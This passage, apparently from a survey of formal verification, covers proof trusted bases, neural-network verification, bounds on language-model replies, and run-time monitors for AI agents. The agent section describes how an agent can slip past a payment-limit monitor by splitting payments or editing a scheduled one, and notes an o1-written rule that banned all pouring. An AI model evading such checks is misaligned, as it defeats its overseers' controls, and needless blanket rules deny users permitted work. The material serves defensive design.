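Every proof about code also depends on a model of the programming language or the processor, and that model may be wrong. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out the limit on a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers down to −32,768, so the compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had expected, and no wrong program resulted. Regehr, who helped test CompCert, notes that confidence in the compiler requires either checking its models of C and the x86 processor or comparing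 its output with that of other compilers.

A proof about machine code still needs a model of the processor, and often of the operating system too. Connecting such a proof to Rust source code would require validated models of Rust, LLVM's internal language, the processor, and the steps that link and load a program, according to *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026). Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also write that no fast high-level language has a satisfactory definition of what certain programs with several threads may do. They recommend writing models that a computer can run, so that engineers can test them against real systems.

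### Axioms and unfinished lemmas

Besides accepting axioms, a proof assistant lets an engineer use a lemma before proving it, by writing `Admitted` in Rocq or `sorry` in Lean in place of the proof. Suppose a proof about the original, faulty `transfer` relies on an admitted lemma that the two accounts always differ. The proof assistant then accepts the main theorem, even though the self-transfer bug remains.

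Searching the main file for `Admitted` can miss an unproved lemma in another file. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, including any use of `sorry`. Rocq's equivalent is `Print Assumptions`, and `dafny audit` lists the unproved assumptions in a Dafny program.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a sham proof of the theorem for which Lean listed four axioms. Three are standard, but the fourth revealed that the proof used `native_decide`. This command compiles and runs a program and accepts its answer, which adds the compiler to the trusted base.

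A clean list is not conclusive either, because the checker can have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture with no `sorry` in it. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to prove "false", from which anything follows. The team released a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

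### Running the checker again

A supplier's report of success is weaker evidence than a fresh run. IronFleet's build tool read Dafny's count of a program's errors but ignored a later message that the prover had crashed. After a crash, the tool therefore reported any program as correct, even one that asserted "false". The prover supplied with IronFleet crashed because its libraries were for a different type of processor.

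Rerunning that build tool would have given the same wrong answer. An auditor should therefore first give the tools a false statement and check that they reject it. It also helps to run the checker directly on a clean machine and to compare the proved theorem with the one in the supplier's claim. For Lean, Keles reports that the comparator tool is becoming the standard way to validate new proofs. Trail of Bits calls for more work on independently written checkers such as lean4lean, since two separate programs are less likely to contain the same bug.

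The auditor must run these checks on the exact version the bank uses. A proof about source code may not apply after a single edit, and one about a compiled program may not apply after a rebuild with a new compiler.

### Proofs that nobody reads

An older objection applies even if every check succeeds. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining its proof to each other, looking for mistakes, finding simpler versions and using the result in their own work, not merely because someone has written down a proof. This can take a long time. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so this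 process cannot happen and people can only believe the proofs blindly or not at all.

De Millo and colleagues also saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a program that differs by one line. They worried that a programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" will stop preparing for failure. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because such errors "should not occur".

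The replies appeared six months later in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport answered that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, whatever a majority thinks. W. D. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers, since nobody reads the output of either. Maurer wanted a verifier to list its assumptions and results, and expected most of a proof to remain valid after a careful change to the program. But Maurer agreed that nobody can prove that a specification matches what users want.

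De Millo and colleagues responded that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as ordinary testing, only the word of people who did verification. The studies of CompCert and the three distributed systems now provide some of that evidence. In both, outsiders tried to break verified software and found hardly any faults in the verified parts. Neither study measured what the same effort would have achieved if spent on testing.

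The three authors also predicted that no verifier would ever accept a real-life program, which seL4 and CompCert have disproved. seL4's history partly supports both sides of the argument about changes, since the team could repair its proof within days after some but needed a year or more after others.

De Millo and Lipton have not given up their position. *I went to the “debate” about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (Computational Complexity, 2021) reports that they and the moderator agreed at the event that their paper with Perlis had stood the test of time. In *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport credits the paper with excellent observations but thinks it offered a false choice between ignoring verification and an unrealistic version of it that only naive supporters defended.

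Machine checking removes much of the need for people to read a proof, because a small program can confirm that each step follows, however long the proof is. But mathematicians who read a proof also ask whether the theorem is worth proving and whether its definitions make sense, and a proof checker cannot check either.

Keles thinks reputation used to fill this gap. When researchers announced a verified compiler or kernel, others assumed the properties were not trivial, because a trivial result would have damaged the researchers' reputations. The work also went through peer review, and other teams built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which is too much for this kind of scrutiny.

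Keles argues that a bug report is easier for a person to judge than a proof, since the report shows one failure that anyone can reproduce. A proof covers every case, and one mistake in a definition, a model or the prover may undermine it. Human reviewers are therefore most useful when they read the theorem, the definitions and the assumptions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Keles notes that in their announcements, Anthropic and DeepMind did state the limits of their claims and what they trusted.

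### An audit of `transfer`

Suppose the supplier's claim rests on a Dafny proof of the repaired `transfer`, and the auditor gets the results below. The supplier could then say that, in version 1.4, a valid call to `transfer` keeps the total unchanged if one unproved lemma is true and no other transfer overlaps with the call. Calling the bank's payment software "formally verified" would be misleading.

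| Question | What the auditor does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Which property? | Reads the contract, then deletes lines of code to see whether the proof fails | The right amount moves, the total stays the same and a self-transfer changes nothing. The contract does not cover who sent the request or whether the bank has already carried it out |
| Which artefact? | Looks up which files Dafny checked | Only the source code of `transfer`. There is no proof about the compiled program or about `handle`, which receives requests from outside |
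| Which assumptions? | Sends invalid requests and runs transfers at the same time | `handle` passes on an amount of −30 without checking it, and overlapping transfers can create money |
| What trusted base? | Runs `dafny audit` and lists the tools | One lemma about `Sum` has no proof. Dafny, its solver, the compiler, the operating system and the processor must also work correctly |
| Checked by whom? | Runs Dafny on a clean machine, first on a false assertion and then on version 1.4 | Dafny rejects the false assertion and accepts version 1.4. Previously, only the supplier had run the proof |
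| Still true of the current version? | Compares the verified file with the one in use, and runs Dafny on the latter | The bank uses version 1.6, in which a programmer has swapped two lines. Dafny rejects it, because the self-transfer bug is back |

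## Specifying and verifying neural networks

Programmers can write a contract for `transfer` because they know what each line is for. A neural network has no such lines, only a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in it, called weights or parameters, until the network gets most of a set of examples right. In a network that detects pedestrians in photographs, no step of the calculation is written in terms of pedestrians, so programmers have nowhere to put an assertion about them.

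An engineer can still put a contract around the network as a whole. The postcondition should be that the network outputs "yes" exactly when the photograph shows a pedestrian, but nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show one. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists this among five challenges to formally verifying AI systems. Developers use labelled examples instead, which specify the right answer only for the photographs they include.

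Neural networks are in one way easier to analyse than ordinary code, because most have no loops or pointers and carry out the same steps on every input. The halting problem therefore does not arise for them. Given enough time, a tool could always decide whether a contract holds for the most common kind of network.

### Properties that people can write down

Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the answer. If F(x) is the network's answer for input x, the network is locally robust at x within a distance ε when:

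```
for every x' with distance(x, x') <= ε:   F(x') = F(x)
```

The distance can be the largest change to any number in the input, written ℓ∞, or the straight-line distance, written ℓ2. With ℓ∞ and ε = 2/255, every colour value in a photograph may change by up to two of its 255 steps.

The formula contains nothing about pedestrians, so it applies to any classifier, and even a network that labels every photograph "no pedestrian" satisfies it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the network is both correct and provably robust.

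Rules for small controllers can be more direct, because the inputs have physical meanings. For example, researchers have built a version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to avoid collisions, from 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft, such as the distance between them, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. One of the ten standard properties is roughly that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "no need to turn" must not have the lowest score.

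Other properties compare two runs. A bank might require its loan-scoring network to be monotonic in income, so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if nothing else changes. It might also require, for fairness, that changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision, though a network that used occupation as a proxy for sex could still pass. A verifier can check such rules, like the hyperproperties described earlier, by analysing two copies of the network together. The standard language for network specifications could not express such rules directly until version 2.0 came out in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

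Some of the competition's test problems, called benchmarks, are meant to test properties closer to what an image means. In one, a second network takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scenery, and generates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The property is that the system's estimate of the distance from the image is close to the distance given to the second network. This resembles "detects the vehicle", but it covers only images that the second network can generate. Another benchmark checks that a robot still recognises objects when its camera moves, though the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

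### Bounding a network's output by hand

Most of the networks in this section use a function called ReLU, which replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Here is a very small network:

```
y = ReLU(x1 + x2) - ReLU(x1 - x2)
```

For the input (1, 0.5), y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose each input can move by up to 0.1, and the property is that y stays above 0.7. The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn:

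```
x1         0.9 to 1.1
x2         0.4 to 0.6
x1 + x2    1.3 to 1.7
x1 - x2    0.3 to 0.7
y          1.3 - 0.7 = 0.6   to   1.7 - 0.3 = 1.4
```

Since 0.6 is below 0.7, this does not prove the property. But no allowed input makes y equal to 0.6, because the sum is 1.3 only when x1 is 0.9, and the difference is 0.7 only when x1 is 1.1. Interval bounds don't account for the fact that the sum and the difference depend on the same x1.

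A verifier can keep the connection by carrying formulas forward as well as ranges. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers here, so they change nothing, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. The true range of y is therefore 0.8 to 1.2, which proves the property.

Verification gets harder when a ReLU can receive both positive and negative numbers. If each number in the input (1, 1) can move by up to 0.5, the sum is between 1 and 3, and the difference, d, is between −1 and 1. Interval bounds show only that y is at least 1 − 1 = 0.

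Linear relaxation replaces the bent graph of ReLU(d) with straight lines above and below it. The line above runs from 0 at d = −1 to 1 at d = 1, so ReLU(d) is at most (d + 1)/2. It follows that:

```
y  >=  (x1 + x2) - (x1 - x2 + 1)/2  =  0.5*x1 + 1.5*x2 - 0.5
```

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.5 when both inputs are 0.5. This is better than 0 but still below 0.7.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem in two at the bend. If d is at least 0, then ReLU(d) = d and y = 2·x2, which is at least 1. If d is at most 0, then ReLU(d) = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 1. One of the two cases always applies, so the property holds. In a larger network, the verifier computes a bound for each half, stops wherever the bound proves the property, and splits the remaining parts again. It usually searches for a counterexample first, since finding one disproves the property without any splitting.

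### What branching costs

Interval bounds take little more work than running the network twice. Branching can take far more, since k neurons that may fall on either side of the bend give up to 2^k cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be up to 2^300 cases, a 91-digit number. Verifiers avoid most of this work because many neurons stay on one side throughout the region and one good bound can settle a huge number of cases at once.

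No known method can verify every neural network quickly. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-hard. One competition benchmark converts 3-SAT problems, a classic hard type of logic puzzle, into networks with one hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also solve all 3-SAT problems quickly.

The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network is written. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen created a benchmark by rewriting networks to compute the same function with more neurons that can fall on either side of the bend. The rewriting doesn't change whether a property holds, but it makes the property harder for verifiers to prove.

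Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they lose some accuracy. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and checked 10,000 test images on each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The leading verifier ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 checks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but its certified accuracy was 60.3%, partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images, compared with 7% for the first network.

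### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver adapted to handle ReLU. At first, checking the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems had a time limit of 116 seconds.

Researchers have held the competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. Its main track had 12 benchmarks in 2024, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report, and 24 in 2026. The 2026 main track contained 3,373 problems on 467 networks, ranging from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. A tool could solve a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are the results for the four leading tools and for SuperSimple, a baseline that uses linear relaxation without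 branching:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Share solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

AI wrote Vibecheck, the tool in second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the competition's organisers, built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8.

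The winner's 94% success rate applies to the competition's problems, not to networks in general. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the two transformers (the type of network behind language models) in the vision benchmark have only two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters. The participants also voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track. However, some people who proposed benchmarks had removed problems that a simple method could solve.

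The network with 138 million parameters is VGGNet16, an image classifier. In its 18 problems, the allowed changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. α,β-CROWN's total score shows that it solved at least one of these problems, but not whether it found proofs or counterexamples.

### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 of these 1,135 answers, and its developer blamed a last-minute bug. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, so developers have a strong reason to be careful.

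The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they notice a wrongly reported proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this. The logic-puzzle benchmark has known answers, and SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that its designers made hard to find.

Rounding causes subtler errors. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds after nearly every step, so a network can violate a property when it runs even though the exact calculation satisfies it. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so the organisers could count one tool's proof of a property and another's refutation of it as both correct. In 2026, counterexamples had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network on them with a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge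 that answers very close to the boundary can still depend on such details.

Users of these tools therefore have to trust a large program, just as they would with an SMT solver. The organisers would eventually like to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Networks designed for certification

Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change much when its input changes slightly. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most K times that distance. If a network with K = 2 gives a photograph a score of 3, where any positive score means "pedestrian", then no change to the photograph smaller than 3/2 = 1.5 can alter the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach, notes that once K is known, certifying an answer takes no more computation than running the network once.

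Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of an ordinary network's layers gives a value for K, but it is usually so large that the certified distance is too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that each have a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. It leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

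Their largest network has two billion parameters, far more than any in the competition. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it classified 57.0% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% for an ℓ2 distance of 36/255. An earlier design with 86 million parameters had reached a certified accuracy of 37.6% without extra training data.

The certified distance is small. It allows a single colour value to change by 36 of its 255 steps, but if the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by less than a tenth of a step. For a distance of 1, about seven times as far, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which classified 41.0% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

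Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter popularised in 2019, works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. If the true share of noisy copies that get this answer is at least p, where p is more than one half, no change within the following ℓ2 distance can alter the result:

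```
R = σ * Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Nobody can test every possible noise, so p has to come from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies each of 1,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian". If the true share were below 99.3%, this would happen in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. One can therefore take p = 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of about 1.23.

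The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the sample was misleading. If p is right, no altered image within that distance can fool the classifier. But someone who certifies a million images this way should expect up to 1,000 wrong certificates. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies, so a company that certifies it and then uses the original classifier has no guarantee.

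### What people have proved about language models

No one has proved a useful property of a large language model for all inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) gives bounds for selected parts of TinyLlama, a small language model, but does not claim a guarantee for every input to a real language model. The strongest results so far cover single prompts or single layers.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a language model will give an acceptable reply to a given prompt. A language model writes its reply one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the possible replies form a tree. The tool always explores the most probable unfinished branch next. It passes each complete reply to an automatic checker, such as a program that looks for insecure code, and adds up the probabilities of the replies that pass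 and those that fail. Suppose the replies that passed have a combined probability of 0.70, those that failed have 0.15, and the tool has not explored the remaining 0.15. The probability of an acceptable reply is then guaranteed to be between 0.70 and 0.85, whereas testing a sample of replies would give only an estimate.

The researchers called a prompt safe if an acceptable reply had a probability of at least 90%, and risky otherwise. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, many of which pressed the model to misbehave. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

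| Model and task | Proved safe | Proved risky | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, insecure code | 54 | 103 | 143 |
| Qwen3-4B, toxic text | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, insecure code | 25 | 155 | 120 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, toxic text | 1 | 279 | 20 |

Checking a prompt took about two minutes, but the tests limited replies to 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and the number of branches grows quickly with reply length. Each guarantee covers only the exact prompt checked, and a prompt can count as "safe" with up to one bad reply in ten.

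*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the same kind of tree, but steered towards harmful replies. The method adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds, so the total never exceeds the true probability of a harmful reply. This can prove that a prompt is dangerous even when harmful replies are too rare for ordinary sampling to catch, but it cannot prove that a prompt is safe.

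Other researchers try to understand a language model by analysing its internal layers. They often train a simpler network to imitate one layer, using features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far such imitations can differ from the real layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each limit covers a range of inputs built from paraphrases of a sentence. In the later layers, both the proved limits and the observed differences were large, so the large limits were not just due to a weak verifier. Retraining one imitation with verification in mind cut its limit by about 90%.

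Ladner and Althoff had to verify each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the full model. They propose to connect the layers by showing that every possible output of one layer lies within the range of inputs they verified for the next. For GPT-2, those ranges are still too small, and at one layer the range would need to be about five times larger.

### Five challenges for verified AI

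Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry first published their list in 2016 and revised it a year later. They started from what any formal verification needs, which is a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a property. A decade later, progress has been uneven:

| Challenge | Why it is hard | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the surroundings | Nobody can list everything that might happen in city traffic | Proofs for small controllers whose surroundings a few equations describe |
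| Specifying the task | Tasks such as recognising people have no formula | A richer specification language, and benchmarks that generate realistic images |
| Modelling systems that learn | A network has a huge number of weights, and they may keep changing | Good bounds for networks with fixed weights, but further training requires a new proof |
| Building fast enough tools | Verifiers must handle large systems, and also questions of probability | Time limits of minutes for problems that once took up to days, and exact bounds for short replies from language models |
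| Designing systems that are correct from the start | Training has to produce the property as well as the skill | Networks built for certification, at some cost in accuracy |

For the second challenge, Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the whole system instead of the network. It is hard to define a pedestrian, but easy to require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object. One can then work out what the detector must do, such as detect anything in the road early enough for the car to brake.

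This partly moves the difficulty to the first challenge. To prove that the car keeps its distance, an engineer needs a model of how objects in the road produce the pixels that the network receives, and of what other road users might do. If the model lets other road users do anything, the proof is impossible, because they could cause a crash however well the car drives. Seshia and colleagues proposed finding the assumptions under which the car is safe and monitoring whether they hold while it drives, as the next section discusses.

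Small controllers avoid much of this problem. One competition benchmark covers nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the whole state of the system. Its safety property must hold in every state within set limits, not just near some test examples. But such a proof applies to the real system only to the extent that its equations describe that system accurately. In another benchmark, about keeping a drone stable, a small network models the physics of flight, so a proof that relies on this network may not hold for a real drone.

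### The limit of scale and the limit of specification

A verifier with unlimited speed would remove only some of these obstacles. It could solve the remaining competition problems, check robustness for any network, and settle every undecided prompt in the language model table. These failures come from scale, and better tools, faster hardware and networks better suited to verification have steadily reduced them.

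The same verifier still could not check whether a network detects pedestrians, because nobody could specify that property formally. Certified accuracy does not provide a specification, since the 41.2% figure covers only test images that people had already labelled. For a new photograph, which has no label, the verifier could prove that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct.

The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities that experts can state rules about, so the main obstacle was scale, which has largely been overcome. Researchers have now certified image classifiers with up to two billion parameters, but the properties still mostly concern small changes to pixels. Language models are limited by both scale and the difficulty of specifying properties. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and use an existing checker instead.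 For toxic text, the checker is itself a neural network, and if it misses a cruel sentence, their tool will count that sentence as acceptable and still produce a valid proof.

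## Checking machine-learning components and AI agents at run time

Engineers who cannot prove that a neural network is correct can still check its outputs before the rest of the system acts on them. The check can be ordinary code, which is much easier to test or verify than the network. It can enforce only properties that the code can measure, but it applies to every input the system receives in use, whereas a robustness proof covers small changes to particular inputs.

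### Model assertions

Suppose a detector finds a car in one video frame, misses it in the next and finds it again in the third. Cars do not vanish for a fraction of a second, so at least one of the three outputs is probably wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing where the car really is. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call such a check a model assertion, which is a function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score, where 0 means no problem. To catch this flickering, the developer supplies a time T and a way to match objects between frames. The assertion fires if an object switches between present and absent more than once within T seconds.

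Other assertions compare a camera with a laser sensor, or flag a heart monitor whose diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds. The researchers wrote six assertions for TV news, traffic video, self-driving cars and heart recordings, each in at most 60 lines of code. For each assertion, they examined 50 flagged cases and found that the model had made a mistake in 88% to 100% of them. The model's confidence in some of these errors was higher than in about 94% of its detections, so a monitor that checked only for low confidence would have missed them.

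Flagged outputs can also help improve the model. When the detector briefly loses a car, a program can fill in the missing position from the neighbouring frames and use the result as a training example. Retraining on 1,000 frames, 750 of them flagged, raised the traffic detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. For heart recordings, accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

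The 88% to 100% figure measures false alarms but not missed errors. Checks for flicker and inconsistent labels miss a car that the detector never finds, or a lorry that it labels "car" in every frame.

### The simplex architecture

Flagging a wrong output is not enough if it could cause a crash within a second, so the simplex architecture adds a backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simpler controller that keeps the system safe, and a monitor that switches to the simpler controller when danger is imminent. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

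The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the network could accelerate between checks. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would cover about 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it would need another 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup if the obstacle is closer than about 43.2 metres.

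This calculation depends on the brakes, the road and the measured distance, but not on how the network works. If the distance comes from another network that has failed to detect the obstacle, the monitor will not switch.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the design as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can affect the physical system only while the monitor allows it. The backup does not have to do the learned controller's job, so the system may be safe but useless while the backup is in charge. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) instead hand control back to the network and retrain it while the system is in use. They applied this to a rover in a field of obstacles and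 to an artificial pancreas.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that run-time checks can replace advance verification even for the backup. Roughly, the monitor allows a step only if it has confirmed that a series of backup commands would be safe from the point where the step would lead. Otherwise, the system follows the last series that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks in this way provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

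### Shielding

In the braking example, a person worked out when to intervene. Shielding computes this automatically from a temporal-logic rule and a rough model of the surroundings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) for agents that learn by trial and error, which might otherwise have to crash many times before learning to avoid crashes.

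One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off up to 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. At 97 litres, opening the valve looks harmless, because the level one second later is at most 99. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank may overflow. The shield finds such traps in four steps:

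1. Turn the rule into an automaton, as for an ordinary runtime monitor, and write a second automaton for how the water level can change.
2. Combine them into a game in which the controller picks the valve setting and the environment picks any change in level that the model allows. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
3. Mark every state that breaks the rule. Then mark every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked one, and repeat until there are no more.
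4. In each unmarked state, block the actions that could lead to a marked state.

The resulting shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of filling could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, it opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation.

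A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action the learner has chosen. If the shield replaces actions, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The researchers tested shields on a robot in a grid, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the water tank. Computing the shield took at most two seconds for the grids, the car and the tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents usually learned faster, though in the Atari game shielded and unshielded agents scored about the same.

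These were small simulated worlds, and somebody had to supply a model of each. If the real tank can fill at 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer holds. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) requires only a range for the probability of each change, which can be estimated from samples. Its shield permits exactly the strategies that satisfy the rule with the required probability in the worst case within those ranges.

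### A payment rule for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for instance to read an email or send a payment. The program that runs the agent can check each call before carrying it out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such checks, in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. The rule "no payment above 100 without confirmation" could be:

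```
rule @confirm_large_payment
trigger Transfer
check
    amount_over_100
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Here `amount_over_100` is a short function in ordinary code. Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider.

Suppose the agent has to pay a supplier 120. If it sends the whole amount, the rule pauses the payment and asks the user. If it sends 60 twice, both payments go through. The agent might split the payment because of an attack, or just because the supplier sent two invoices. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes three purchases of $90 that each respect a $100 limit but together break a daily limit of $250. Checking each purchase more accurately would not help, because the daily limit applies to their total.

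The repair is a condition on a running total, such as "payments in the last 24 hours plus this one exceed 100". The author must then decide which payments to add together. This table shows what happens after a first payment of 60 to the supplier:

| Second payment of 60 | Limit on each payment | Total for each account | Total for all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the same account | Allowed | Needs confirmation | Needs confirmation |
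| To the supplier's other account | Allowed | Allowed | Needs confirmation |
| To an unrelated shop | Allowed | Allowed | Needs confirmation, perhaps needlessly |

If the monitor counts only completed payments, two payments of 60 made at the same moment could both pass. The monitor should therefore add each amount to the total when it approves the payment. The rule must also cover every tool that can change an amount. Otherwise the agent could schedule a payment of 60 and then edit it to 600.

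*APEX* (2026) tested a daily budget for agents that buy access to online services. The system refused requests that would exceed the budget, so spending fell by 27.3% and only 52.8% of requests succeeded. These results show that the limit held, but not whether the refused purchases were worth making.

### How well the rules work

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. Their rules flagged 333 (79%) of the programs, or 91% excluding two categories in which the agent had not produced the faulty code requested. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. The rules also stopped a robot agent in a simulated home from carrying out any dangerous tasks. Without them, it had carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. Evaluating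 the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average.

These results are favourable partly because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a tenth of the cases, those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. But one of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check the whole run instead of one call. One of their rules requires an agent to validate certain files before another tool uses them. Before each call, an SMT solver compares the rules with the log so far. The researchers compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent, which limits the arguments each tool may receive, and with Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. They used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule:

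| System | Violations missed, out of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 3 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 38 | 12 |
| Progent | 32 | 47 |
| Claude as judge | 24 | 5 |

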